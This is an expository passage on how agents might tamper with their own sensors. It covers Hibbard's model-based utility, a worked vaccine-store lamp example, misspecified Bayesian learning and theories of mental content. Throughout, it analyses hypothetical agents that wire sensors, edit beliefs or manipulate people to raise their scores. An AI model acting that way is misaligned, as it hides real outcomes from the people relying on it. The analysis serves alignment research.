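Hibbard looked for a solution in his own motives. When he wrote the paper, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them he believed they were resting. He judged their happiness from his mental model rather than from what he could see at that moment, and he would have avoided any delusion that made the model inaccurate. Films didn't mislead him about the dogs because he used what he saw on screen to update a model of a make-believe world.

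His design computes utility in two steps. First, the agent finds the program that best explains its history,

$$q_0 = \operatorname*{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the program's length. Suppose the agent has made three observations, 1, 0 and 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8, independently each time, gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that produces 0 and 1 equally often gives it 0.125. The fit is almost equal, so if the equal-odds program is even one bit shorter, the agent chooses it. With a longer record, fit would matter more than length.

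Second, the agent averages a utility function over the internal states of that program:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

Here $z$ is a complete history of internal states. If the utility function depends on only one variable at one time, the formula reduces to the belief-weighted sum from the vaccine store example. The agent conditions on a single best model, so it ignores any remaining uncertainty about which model is right.

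The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model it will apply to. Hibbard's solution is for the designer to write a specification, a description that the agent later matches to some structure in its model. During a training period, the agent follows a separate utility function that rewards it for learning how its environment works. After a set number of steps, or once its predictions are accurate enough, it matches the specification to the model and switches to its mature utility function. Hibbard suggests that people do something similar when they learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

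### Hibbard's two examples

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which are each true or false. They change according to

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \;\text{ with probability } 0.99, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". With probability 0.01, $s_t$ takes the opposite value. The agent normally sees $s$ and $v$, but never $r$. It also has a delusion box, an action that overwrites both observations with values of its choice. Its utility is 1 when another of its actions, $a$, matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

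The agent first has to discover that $r$ exists. Except when noise interferes, its two observations usually repeat a cycle of seven pairs, longer than two true-or-false variables could produce without a third. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if uninterrupted, so something outside the agent must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate explanations of the simplest possible form, and only two equivalent versions of the true rules reproduced the cycle. He grants that an unlucky run of noise could lead the agent to a wrong model, but considers this very unlikely.

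Once the agent has the right model, it can work out its best guess for $r$. If it guesses as well as possible, its utility is the larger of two probabilities:

$$u(h) = \max\big\{ P(r_t = \text{true} \mid h),\; P(r_t = \text{false} \mid h) \big\}.$$

With unaltered observations this equals 1, because $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, which the agent has just seen. If the agent overwrites its observations, it must predict $r$ from increasingly old information. Each step adds another chance that the noise has flipped a value, and the rules carry these flips forward. Hibbard's rules imply that the agent's guess would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps without unaltered observations, and about 51% after 350. Overwriting brings no benefit to offset this loss, so the agent doesn't do it.

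This result might depend entirely on the variable being unobserved, so Hibbard's second example uses a variable that the agent can observe. The variable, $s$, keeps its value for four steps and then changes to a random value, which may be the same as before. The agent has one observation, $o$, which equals $s$ unless the agent overwrites it. Its utility is 1 if its previous action matches "the environment variable that is observed". If the agent observes honestly, it can predict $s$ perfectly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting $o$, it loses track of $s$ and averages 0.5.

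An observation-based version of the task would reward the agent for matching $o$ instead of $s$. The agent could then overwrite $o$ with its latest guess and score 1 on every step. Overwriting raises the score of an agent rewarded for matching $o$ by 0.125 and lowers the score of an agent rewarded for matching $s$ by 0.375, even though $o$ and $s$ are always equal when the agent observes without overwriting.

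The specification therefore has to pick out the hidden state $s$, not the observation $o$, so the agent's model must distinguish them. The agent learns the difference during training by overwriting $o$ for a step or two and then stopping. When $o$ returns to its earlier value, the agent can infer that a separate variable had kept that value while $o$ was overwritten. Without some experience of overwriting $o$, the agent would have no evidence that $o$ and $s$ could differ.

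### Wiring the lamp

Suppose the maintenance program can, without penalty, wire the vaccine store's lamp so that it always shows green. This is sensor tampering, an action that changes how observations relate to the state of the world beyond the intended range. The program's world model includes the wire's effect, so its hidden state now covers the condition of both the lamp and the store. A wired lamp shows green with probability 1 whether the store is cold or warm, so by Bayes's rule, a green reading leaves the probability of cold at 0.8.

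The table gives the expected utility of each plan to an agent that values the lamp and to one that values the store. The agent that values the lamp gets 100 if the lamp is green after the agent has acted. A repair lowers either agent's utility by 10.

| Plan | Lamp-valuing agent | Store-valuing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lamp and the store alone | 78 | 80 |
| Repair the store without looking | 85 | 90 |
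| Look at the lamp, repair on red | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| Wire the lamp, leave the store alone | 100 | 80 |
| Wire the lamp, repair the store | 90 | 90 |

The lamp-valuing agent gets 85 from a repair because a cold store still shows red 5% of the time. Looking first raises this to 91.1, assuming the two readings are independent given the store's condition. Wiring the lamp to show green gives the agent 100, so it then has no reason to choose a repair. Its estimate of 100 is accurate, since the lamp will be green, but the store is no more likely to be cold than if the agent had done nothing.

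If the store-valuing agent wires the lamp before looking, it can no longer tell when a repair is needed. Its best plan is then to repair the store regardless, which is worth 90. If it leaves the lamp unwired, it can get 95.8. Wiring the lamp would therefore lose it 5.8, which is the value of the information the lamp provides.

The lamp-valuing agent doesn't need to be sure that the wire will work. If the wiring fails, its expected utility is 78, the same as if it had done nothing. Trying the wire is therefore better than repairing the store without looking if the probability of success is above (85 − 78) / (100 − 78) = 0.32. Ring and Orseau's inequality, with $\bar r$ = 0.85, gives a threshold of 0.87. Theirs is higher because they assume the worst about using the box and the best about not using it. An agent is certain to switch above their threshold, but many agents would switch at lower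 probabilities.

The store-valuing agent has only a limited reason to protect the lamp. If wiring the lamp also saved electricity worth 6 points, the agent would wire it and repair the store, for a total of 96. If a repair subtracted only 1 point, the lamp would be of no use to the agent, which would have no reason to keep it accurate. The agent also has no use for the lamp after its last decision. But if the store might break down tomorrow, tomorrow's reading is valuable, and the agent has a reason to leave the lamp alone today.

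Hibbard proves that an agent of his kind won't change its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, makes changes only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that the environment can't read or alter. Such an agent judges a proposed change by its current utility function. In the clinic, the store-valuing agent therefore wouldn't rewrite itself to value the lamp, even though it would then be guaranteed 100. The rewritten agent would wire the lamp and leave the store alone, which the present agent values at 80. For the same reason, a lamp-valuing agent wouldn't rewrite itself to value the store, so the result is not specific to state-based utility.

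### Limits of the design

Hibbard argues from examples and says he has not proved that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. His examples also leave out much of what makes real tasks hard, because the agent can't affect the variables it cares about. It can only guess their values and choose whether to observe them, so it never has to give up good information for something else it values. Wiring the lamp to save electricity is a simple case where an agent would have to.

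The motive to observe also depends on the agent remaining uncertain. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model and knows the current state can predict everything that follows. Hibbard acknowledges that observing would then have no extra value under a model-based utility function. If the noise in his first example were zero, the agent could overwrite its observations indefinitely and still guess $r$ correctly. This would do no harm while the model remained accurate, but the agent could not notice if the environment began to behave differently.

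Another difficulty is that the agent must match the specification to something in a model it has built for itself. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that is 1 if John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. A specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. It may also match several things. In the clinic, "the condition that turns the lamp green" could match either the temperature of the store or the voltage in the lamp's circuit. If the agent settled on the voltage, it would still wire the lamp, even though its utility would be state-based.

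The approach therefore depends on how much the designer knows about the environment. For chess, the designer can write the complete model and define utility on it directly. For the physical world, Hibbard expects designers to know enough to write usable specifications. He considers a model-based utility function impossible if they know nothing about the environment, but points out that other approaches have the same problem. Such designers couldn't write a sensible function of observations either, and a reward channel that accurately reflects what the agent should do already requires a great deal of knowledge.

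The model also has to be accurate, because an agent with a bad model can come to harm even if it doesn't wirehead. Hibbard's short summary of the idea, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

Finally, an agent that observes the world accurately can still manipulate what its utility function refers to. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), discusses agents that learn what people value and then try to satisfy them. Such an agent could change people to make them easier to satisfy, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. He proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. For example, the agent would judge tomorrow's clinic by what the staff value today, so it would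 gain nothing by persuading them to value warm vaccines.

### State-based utility as a function of history

The distinction between the two kinds of utility is open to a serious objection. The agent computes its belief from its history, so a state-based utility averaged over beliefs is itself a function of history:

$$U(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(z).$$

By the law of total expectation, maximizing the expected value of $U(h)$ leads to the same policy as maximizing the expected value of $u(z)$. Hibbard's formula also has $u(h)$ on its left-hand side. If every state-based utility is equivalent to some function of what the agent has seen and done, why should an agent with such a utility behave differently from one with a utility on observations?

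The difference is that a history contains actions as well as observations. In the vaccine store, $U$ is 97.4 after a green reading from an untouched lamp and 80 after a green reading from a lamp the agent has wired. A function of observations alone would have to give both histories the same value, because the observation is identical. Hibbard says his result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's because their agents' utility functions use only observations, while his also uses actions. Without actions, the function could not reflect whether the agent had blinded itself.

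With richer observations, a utility function on observations alone could sometimes achieve the same result. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that classifies agents by what their utility functions take as input, describes Alice, who cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. A utility function on observations could also explain her refusal if it gave a very low value to the experience of entering the simulation. Similarly, the clinic could install a camera and give a low value to any picture of the agent wiring the lamp. But the designer would have to anticipate every method of tampering and what it would look like. With a state-based utility function, the designer only has to give values to "cold" and "warm", and the agent's model determines how much each history is worth, including histories the designer never considered.

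If a utility function can be any function of the complete history, then any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer, as Dewey pointed out. The function only has to assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 to all others. The fact that a state-based utility is a function of history therefore implies very little about how the agent will behave.

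The distinction is mainly about how an agent computes its utility, which its behaviour often does not reveal. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* concludes that an observer can usually construct utility functions of several types that fit the same actions, and suggests choosing the simplest. For Alice, the simplest is a function of the environment, because the alternative needs special exceptions for certain experiences. An agent that doesn't know it can fool its sensors is harder to classify because it may act the same way whether it values its observations or the world. For example, a store-valuing agent whose model left out the wire would also value a green reading from a wired lamp at 97.4.

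The essay also describes agents that value their own internal states, which are easy to confuse with agents that use their beliefs to estimate the value of the world. Suppose the maintenance program could edit its own memory, changing its probability that the store is cold from 0.8 to 1. An agent that valued the stored number would make the change and score 100. The store-valuing agent would use its present belief to predict that the store would still be cold with probability 0.8, and that its edited self would never order a repair, since no lamp reading can lower a probability of 1. It would value the edit at 80, compared with 95.8 for looking at the lamp and acting on the reading. This assumes that the agent evaluates the edit with its present model, and the evaluation is more complicated if the model itself can change.

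### General utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter have since extended AIXI to a broad class of utility functions on histories. Their agent still averages over all the environments in AIXI's mixture, but rewards are optional, so an environment can produce observations without rewards. One of their reasons is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They say it may be desirable for alignment to let users specify the utility function separately from the rest of the agent.

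They require the function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the total. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, the agent can press a button once, at any step $t$, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. It also makes the function bounded, so de Blanc's problem doesn't arise.

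Some of the environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations after a finite number of steps, and there is no general method for detecting and removing them. A utility function on histories must therefore assign a value to histories that end early. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. They propose evaluating these histories with the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst continuation that the utility function allows.

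Whether the end of the interaction is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, whereas action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. If the end means death, with no reward afterwards, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 in this environment. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral also has some computational advantages, but say that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

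Their extension covers an agent that values the vaccine store. If the agent estimates the store's value each day from its history and adds up the discounted estimates, the total is a continuous function of the history, so the result guarantees that the agent has an optimal policy. But the function's inputs are still actions and observations, and someone has to supply the rule that turns them into an estimate of the store's condition. In Hibbard's design, the agent matches a specification to a variable in its single best model. AIXI has no single model to search for such a variable, because it averages over a vast number of programs. These programs may have nothing in common except the observations they predict, and many may contain no variable that corresponds to "cold".

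## When the agent is wrong about its own senses

An agent with a state-based utility function does not value a green lamp in itself, but it relies on its sensor model to infer from the lamp whether the store is cold. Hibbard's agents do not tamper with their observations because they have already learned how their senses work. If the sensor model is wrong, an agent can value a cold store and still misjudge how likely the store is to be cold. It may even wire the lamp to stay green, believing that this protects the vaccines.

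For this purpose, perception can be accurate even with a noisy sensor, as long as the sensor model describes the noise correctly. Suppose a less reliable lamp shows green in 60% of cold stores and 40% of warm ones. An agent that knows these figures raises its estimate from 80 to only 85.7 when it sees green, and 85.7% of the stores it values at that figure will be cold. An agent that mistakes this lamp for the original one raises its estimate to 97.4 when it sees green. It then expects about one in 40 of these stores to be warm, when the true figure is one in seven.

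The sensor model has to be right about how observations relate to the variables that the utility function uses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full physical state is unchanged, but the image no longer shows the features that matter for the task. Some variation in the relation between the image and those features is harmless, since it also changes when an agent turns its head. The paper's definition of sensor tampering therefore allows for an intended range of variation.

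### How far a wrong belief can move the estimate

Let $q$ be the agent's belief and $q^*$ the belief it would have reached from the same history with a correct model. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(q, q^*) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |q(z) - q^*(z)|,$$

which is the amount of probability that would have to move between states to turn one belief into the other. Moving probability from one state to another changes the utility estimate by the amount moved times the difference between the two utilities. This difference can't exceed the gap between the best and worst states, so

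$$\Big| \sum_z q(z)\,u(z) - \sum_z q^*(z)\,u(z) \Big| \;\le\; (u_{\max} - u_{\min})\; \mathrm{TV}(q, q^*).$$

In the vaccine store the range of utility is 100, so an error of 0.01 in the probability of cold moves the estimate by 1 point. With more than two states, the true error can be much smaller than the bound, because the misplaced probability may lie on states that are equally good. For example, an agent can be completely wrong about the colour of the compressor without misjudging the store's utility. If the range is huge, the bound can be large even when the distance is small. If one state had a utility of a million points, a distance of 0.001 could move the estimate by 1,000.

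The bound limits how far the agent's estimate can be from the best estimate available from the same history. The estimate can still be far from the truth, since even an agent with a perfect model will value a warm store at 80 before it looks.

### A lamp that may be stuck

Suppose the original lamp may have a hidden fault. With probability 0.2 it is permanently stuck on green, and otherwise it works as before. The store's condition stays constant while the agent takes its readings.

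After $n$ green readings in a row, a cold store with a stuck lamp has a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a warm store with a stuck lamp has a weight of 0.04. Neither figure changes, because a stuck lamp is certain to show green. The weights for a working lamp shrink with each reading, to $0.64 \times 0.95^n$ for a cold store and $0.16 \times 0.10^n$ for a warm one. The correct probability of cold is therefore

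$$\frac{0.16 + 0.64 \times 0.95^n}{0.20 + 0.64 \times 0.95^n + 0.16 \times 0.10^n}.$$

The table compares the resulting estimates with those of an agent that doesn't know about the fault.

| Green readings in a row | Estimate ignoring the fault | Correct estimate | Probability that the lamp is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 97.4 | 93.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 0.26 |
| 5 | almost 100 | 94.2 | 0.29 |
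| 20 | almost 100 | 90.7 | 0.47 |
| 100 | almost 100 | 80.4 | 0.98 |

The correct estimate peaks after two readings and then falls, even though every reading is green. A working lamp on a cold store shows red about once in 20 readings, so a long run of greens suggests the lamp is stuck. A stuck lamp gives no evidence about the store, so the estimate falls back towards 80. With a repair still costing 10, an agent that knows the lamp might be stuck should order one after 23 greens in a row, when its estimate drops below 90, while an agent that doesn't know this will never order one.

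A red reading can now raise the correct estimate. After 20 greens, one red raises the estimate from 90.7 to almost 100, because it proves the lamp works and the 20 greens were real evidence.

The sensor model needs to capture how errors are related across readings, as well as the error rate for a single reading. If the lamp stuck independently at each reading with probability 0.2, five greens would justify an estimate of 99.9. An agent that knows how often the lamp fails but treats permanent failures as independent will be almost as overconfident as one that doesn't know about the fault.

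A second lamp can therefore do more than further readings of the first. If each lamp has an independent 0.2 chance of being stuck, one green from each gives an estimate of 97.9, which no run of greens from a single lamp can reach. A green from a third lamp raises it to 99.4. But if both lamps depend on the same circuit, so that they are either both stuck or both working, one green from each gives 94.7, the same as two greens from one lamp.

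Overlooking the fault also breaks the result that an agent can't expect to raise its estimate by looking. A lamp that may be stuck shows green with probability 0.824, instead of the 0.78 that the ignorant agent expects. Over many stores, that agent's estimate after one look averages

$$0.824 \times 97.4 + 0.176 \times 18.2 = 83.5,$$

although no store has changed and their average value is still 80.

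### What updating converges to

More readings don't help the ignorant agent, because its model gives the stuck lamp a probability of zero, and Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so zero stays zero. An agent that starts by giving the stuck lamp even a 1 in 1,000 probability will be 97% sure of the fault after 200 greens.

Statisticians call a model misspecified if its possibilities do not include the true process. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the updated probabilities still end up within a limited set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a broad class of models that the probability concentrates near the hypotheses allowed by the prior that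 have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. The agent therefore becomes confident in whichever wrong hypothesis best fits the data.

The best fit can be wrong about the one thing the agent cares about. Suppose the store is warm and a loose contact makes the lamp show green in 60% of readings, at random. The agent considers only a cold store, with green 95% of the time, and a warm one, with green 10% of the time. If the true rate of green is $f$ and a hypothesis gives it as $p$, the divergence per reading is

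$$\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, p) = f \log \frac{f}{p} + (1 - f) \log \frac{1 - f}{1 - p}.$$

With $f$ = 0.6 and natural logarithms, this is 0.56 for "cold" and 0.75 for "warm", so the agent becomes certain that the store is cold, which is false. After 100 readings, 60 of them green, it gives odds of more than a billion to one in favor of "cold". It would converge to "cold" for any rate of green above about 56%, and to "warm" for any lower rate.

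At the exact rate where the two hypotheses fit equally well, the evidence favors neither in the long run, and the agent's belief keeps swinging between near-certainty of cold and near-certainty of warm. Berk gave an example showing that the updated probabilities need not converge. Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which they do converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

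An agent that acts on its beliefs affects what data it receives. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, observes the consequence and updates a possibly misspecified model. They note that its choice of action sometimes never settles. This can happen if the data from each action best fit a hypothesis under which a different action is optimal, so the agent keeps switching.

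Such an agent could notice that something is wrong by checking its predictions against its readings. An agent that is sure the store is cold should expect about five reds in 100 readings, and the chance of none is only 0.6%. But Bayesian updating does not include this check. Dividing by the probability of the observation rescales the probability of every hypothesis equally, so an observation that all the hypotheses predict badly leaves the agent as confident as one they all predict well.

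### Three agents that can wire the lamp

Three store-valuing agents each have a lamp without the fault, which they can again wire to show green without penalty. The informed agent, from the earlier comparison, models the effect of the wire correctly. The unaware agent's model leaves out this effect, so it expects a wired lamp to behave like any other. The misled agent has wrongly learned that wiring the lamp makes the store cold.

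| Agent | Best plan that starts with wiring | Best plan without wiring | Estimate after wiring and seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90 | 95.8 | 80 |
| Unaware | 95.8 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| Misled | 100 | 95.8 | 100 |

The first two columns of figures give each agent's own expected utility. The last column assumes that the agent has not ordered a repair, in which case the correct figure is 80 for all three.

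The informed agent leaves the lamp alone, as before. The unaware agent expects wiring to make no difference, so even a tiny penalty would deter it. If it wired the lamp by accident, its estimate would jump to 97.4, but it doesn't foresee this, so the jump can't motivate it. This assumes the agent plans with its model. An agent that repeated whatever had come before a rise in its estimate could learn to wire lamps. Only the misled agent has a motive to wire the lamp. It expects wiring to get it a cold store without any penalty, and it will leave the store unrepaired.

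The misled agent could plausibly arrive at its belief by settling on the best explanation its model allows. Suppose it learned from records of clinics where someone had wired the lamp, and its model has no variable for the lamp's wiring. It can then consider only two hypotheses, that wiring leaves the store as it was or that wiring makes it cold. The first predicts green in 78% of these clinics and the second in 95%, and the lamp was green in all of them. Each wired lamp multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 1.22, so 20 of them raise the odds about fiftyfold.

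Hibbard acknowledges a milder version of this danger. In his first example, random noise in the environment might coincide with one of the agent's actions, and the agent might then learn a model in which the hidden variable depends on that action. He thinks this is very unlikely given enough training. The misled agent's error, however, doesn't come from chance, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident.

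The agent could discover the error by removing the wire. If the lamp then went back to red, the store had probably been warm all along. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The robot starts with a clear view and can restore it later. A model that learns to predict the robot's observations can therefore predict better by tracking the real diamonds, because they will come back into view. If the clinic's wire were permanent and the lamp were the only sensor, later readings would not help the agent discover its error.

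Everitt and colleagues argue that even when an agent has no incentive to alter its own predictive model, a design like Hibbard's must meet two conditions to prevent tampering. The agent's observations must sometimes show whether it is making progress on the task, and whatever computes the reward must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The misled agent might fail either condition, because it may have a false belief about the store or its designers may have misunderstood what its variable stands for.

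### A false belief or a variable about the lamp

The designers labelled the two values of the misled agent's variable $V$ "cold" and "warm", but these labels have no effect on how the program works. If $V$ stands for the condition of the store, the agent is wrong about what wiring does. If $V$ stands for whether the lamp's circuit is set to show green, the agent is right about wiring, but it values the lamp and its designers gave $V$ the wrong name.

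Philosophers face the same question about thoughts. The simplest answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the crude causal theory, is that a mental representation stands for whatever causes it. This theory makes error impossible. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and thinks "cat", the paper has caused the thought, so the thought must stand for "cat or crumpled paper" and is true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. In the clinic, cold stores and wired lamps both set $V$ to "cold", so on the crude theory $V$ stands for "the store is cold or someone has wired the lamp", and the agent has made no mistake.

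Fodor proposed a solution called asymmetric dependency in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Paper can prompt the thought "cat" only because cats do. If cats stopped prompting the thought, paper would stop too, but if paper stopped, cats would still prompt it. On this account, the thought is therefore about cats. The test doesn't seem to justify the designers' label for $V$. Wiring came to affect $V$ only because it turned lamps green, and a cold store also affects $V$ only by turning the lamp green. Both connections depend on the lamp, so the test, if anything, suggests that $V$ is about the lamp.

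### Functions and selection

Another group of theories, called teleological theories or teleosemantics, starts from the idea of a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. If a representation has a function, then an error is a failure to perform that function.

Fred Dretske proposed that a representation stands for what it has the function of indicating. On his definition, one thing indicates another if, under the right background conditions, the second is certain given the first. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring it, but not if squirrels ring it too. Since 2.6% of green lamps are on warm stores, a green lamp indicates a cold store only if the background conditions rule those cases out.

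Dretske also found a problem with his own proposal, which he illustrated with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have misled the bacteria. But their function might equally be to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, in which case they have worked perfectly. $V$ has the same ambiguity, since the program can track the store's temperature only by tracking the lamp.

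Dretske answered that a creature can represent the distant feature if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer signals can then substitute for that feature. A program that learned to set $V$ from thermometers, door sensors and spoiled vials as well as lamps would have a better claim to represent the store. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning. The requirement also seems to imply that senses that work from birth cannot misrepresent, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

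Ruth Millikan argued that what a representation means depends on how an organism uses it. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and this helped its ancestors survive only when the thing was food. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal therefore means "frog food". The signal didn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be useful.

This theory gives a definite answer for the clinic, but the answer depends on the program's history. The part of the program that orders repairs uses $V$. If the developers tried many versions and kept those that preserved the vaccines, $V$ was useful when it matched the condition of the store, so it means that the store is cold, and the misled agent is mistaken. If they kept the versions whose lamps were green most often, $V$ means that the lamp is green, and the agent is right that wiring achieves this.

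Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan involves imaginary creatures called kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red, which they enjoy. These kimu began climbing a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so escaped the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here" and has nothing to do with red. Yet kimu will walk happily into a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag there, and they may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence. By the same reasoning, if the developers in the clinic kept versions of the program because patients stayed healthy, $V$ might be about patients, whom the program cannot detect.

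Karen Neander's version of the theory avoids this result. She holds that a perceptual signal stands for what evolution selected the system to respond to. No kimu's eye ever responded to the absence of snorf, so the signal is about red. She rules out nearer causes, such as the light entering the eye, by adding that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the coloured object. By the same reasoning, if the developers selected the program for responding to the store's temperature, it responds to the lamp as a means of doing so, and $V$ is about the store.

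Fodor objected that selection can't separate features that always occur together. If flies and small, dark, moving things were the same objects in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, which is that selection depends on causes. Hearts make a thumping noise whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. Temperature and lamp colour can likewise play different causal roles in training, even if they always change together. If the developers scored the program with their own thermometer, temperature determined which versions they kept. This reply doesn't settle the case of the frog, because detecting small, dark things and swallowing food both helped its ancestors survive.

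In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that neither informational nor teleological theories are enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate contents that people ordinarily assume mental representations have.

### Optimization without biology

In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski argues for a version of teleosemantics that doesn't depend on evolution. He proposes that a symbol means what something has optimized it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. The information they share is symmetric, but the map-maker adjusts the map to fit the land. Demski's view also allows for beliefs that are wrong throughout. If a blindfolded person in Paris thinks she is in London, her detailed picture of her surroundings may be entirely false, but it is still about those surroundings.

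On this view, $V$ may have more than one meaning if several processes shape it. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers a speaker who says "wire" when he means a hose. He does mean a hose, but the word "wire" still doesn't mean hose, because the wider community of speakers corrects such uses. Similarly, the clinic's designers may have intended $V$ to match the store, while the training procedure made it match the lamp.

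The essay's title refers to a well-known objection to theories that base meaning on history. In the objection, a freak accident in a swamp assembles a perfect replica of a man. Nothing in the replica's past has selected or optimized his thoughts, so these theories imply that his thoughts are about nothing, at least until he starts to look around. Demski sees two options. One is to insist on actual history and accept this result. David Papineau defends a similar position by comparing teleosemantics to the claim that water is H₂O, which an imaginary liquid that behaves like water wouldn't refute. The other option is to ask only whether a thing's structure looks optimized. The replica's thoughts then have meaning, but so does "1+1=2" when drifting gas particles happen to spell it out.

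The historical option looks stranger for software than for biology. Two developers could produce identical programs, one by scoring against a thermometer and the other by scoring against the lamp. The programs would behave identically in every situation, but on the historical view one would value a cold store and the other a green lamp. Most defenders of teleological theories already accept that physical duplicates can differ in this way.

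*Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a dialogue about what the internal activity of neural networks represents, applies the historical view to trained systems. Suppose a pattern of activity in a network usually responds to horses but also responds to a cow at night. A researcher who looked only at correlations would conclude that the pattern means "horse, or cow at night". If the researcher instead looked at what training optimized the pattern to do, they could conclude that it means "horse" and that the network sometimes makes mistakes.

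Commenters on the dialogue object that training scores the network as a whole, so there may be no pressure on any single part to represent anything as well defined as a horse. They also argue that if no cow at night ever appeared in training, nothing selected against the network's response to one, so that response is hard to call a malfunction. The same would be true of $V$ and wired lamps if the developers' thermometer had never been in a clinic with a wired lamp.

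One commenter suggests judging an error by the predictions that follow from it. Suppose the network responds to the cow with its horse pattern. If it predicts that a flashlight will reveal a horse, it is wrong. If it predicts an even chance of a plain brown coat or black-and-white patches, the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night". The designers can test the misled agent the same way by giving it a thermometer. If the agent wires the lamp, predicts a low temperature and revises its belief about wiring when the thermometer reads 20 °C, it was using $V$ as a variable about the store. If $V$ stays at "cold" and the agent keeps wiring lamps, it was using $V$ as a variable about the lamp, whatever the developers selected it for.

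## When observations cannot settle what the agent values

An agent can have a correct sensor model and still never learn whether it has what it values. Suppose the lamp on the vaccine store works exactly as the agent believes, but some suppliers deliver counterfeit vials. The agent wants the vials to be both cold and genuine. The lamp responds only to temperature, and a counterfeit vial gets just as cold as a genuine one.

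### Hypotheses with the same predictions

Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be two hypotheses about the world. After a history $h_t$, Bayes's rule gives their odds as

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid h_t)}{P(M_2 \mid h_t)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{P(x_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, M_1)}{P(x_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, M_2)}.$$

The policy does not appear in the formula because the agent chooses its actions from its history, so it would choose them with the same probabilities under either hypothesis. If both hypotheses give every observation the same probability whatever the agent does, every fraction in the product is 1 and the odds never change from their prior value. Utility does not appear either, so the odds can stay fixed even when one hypothesis describes an excellent world and the other a terrible one.

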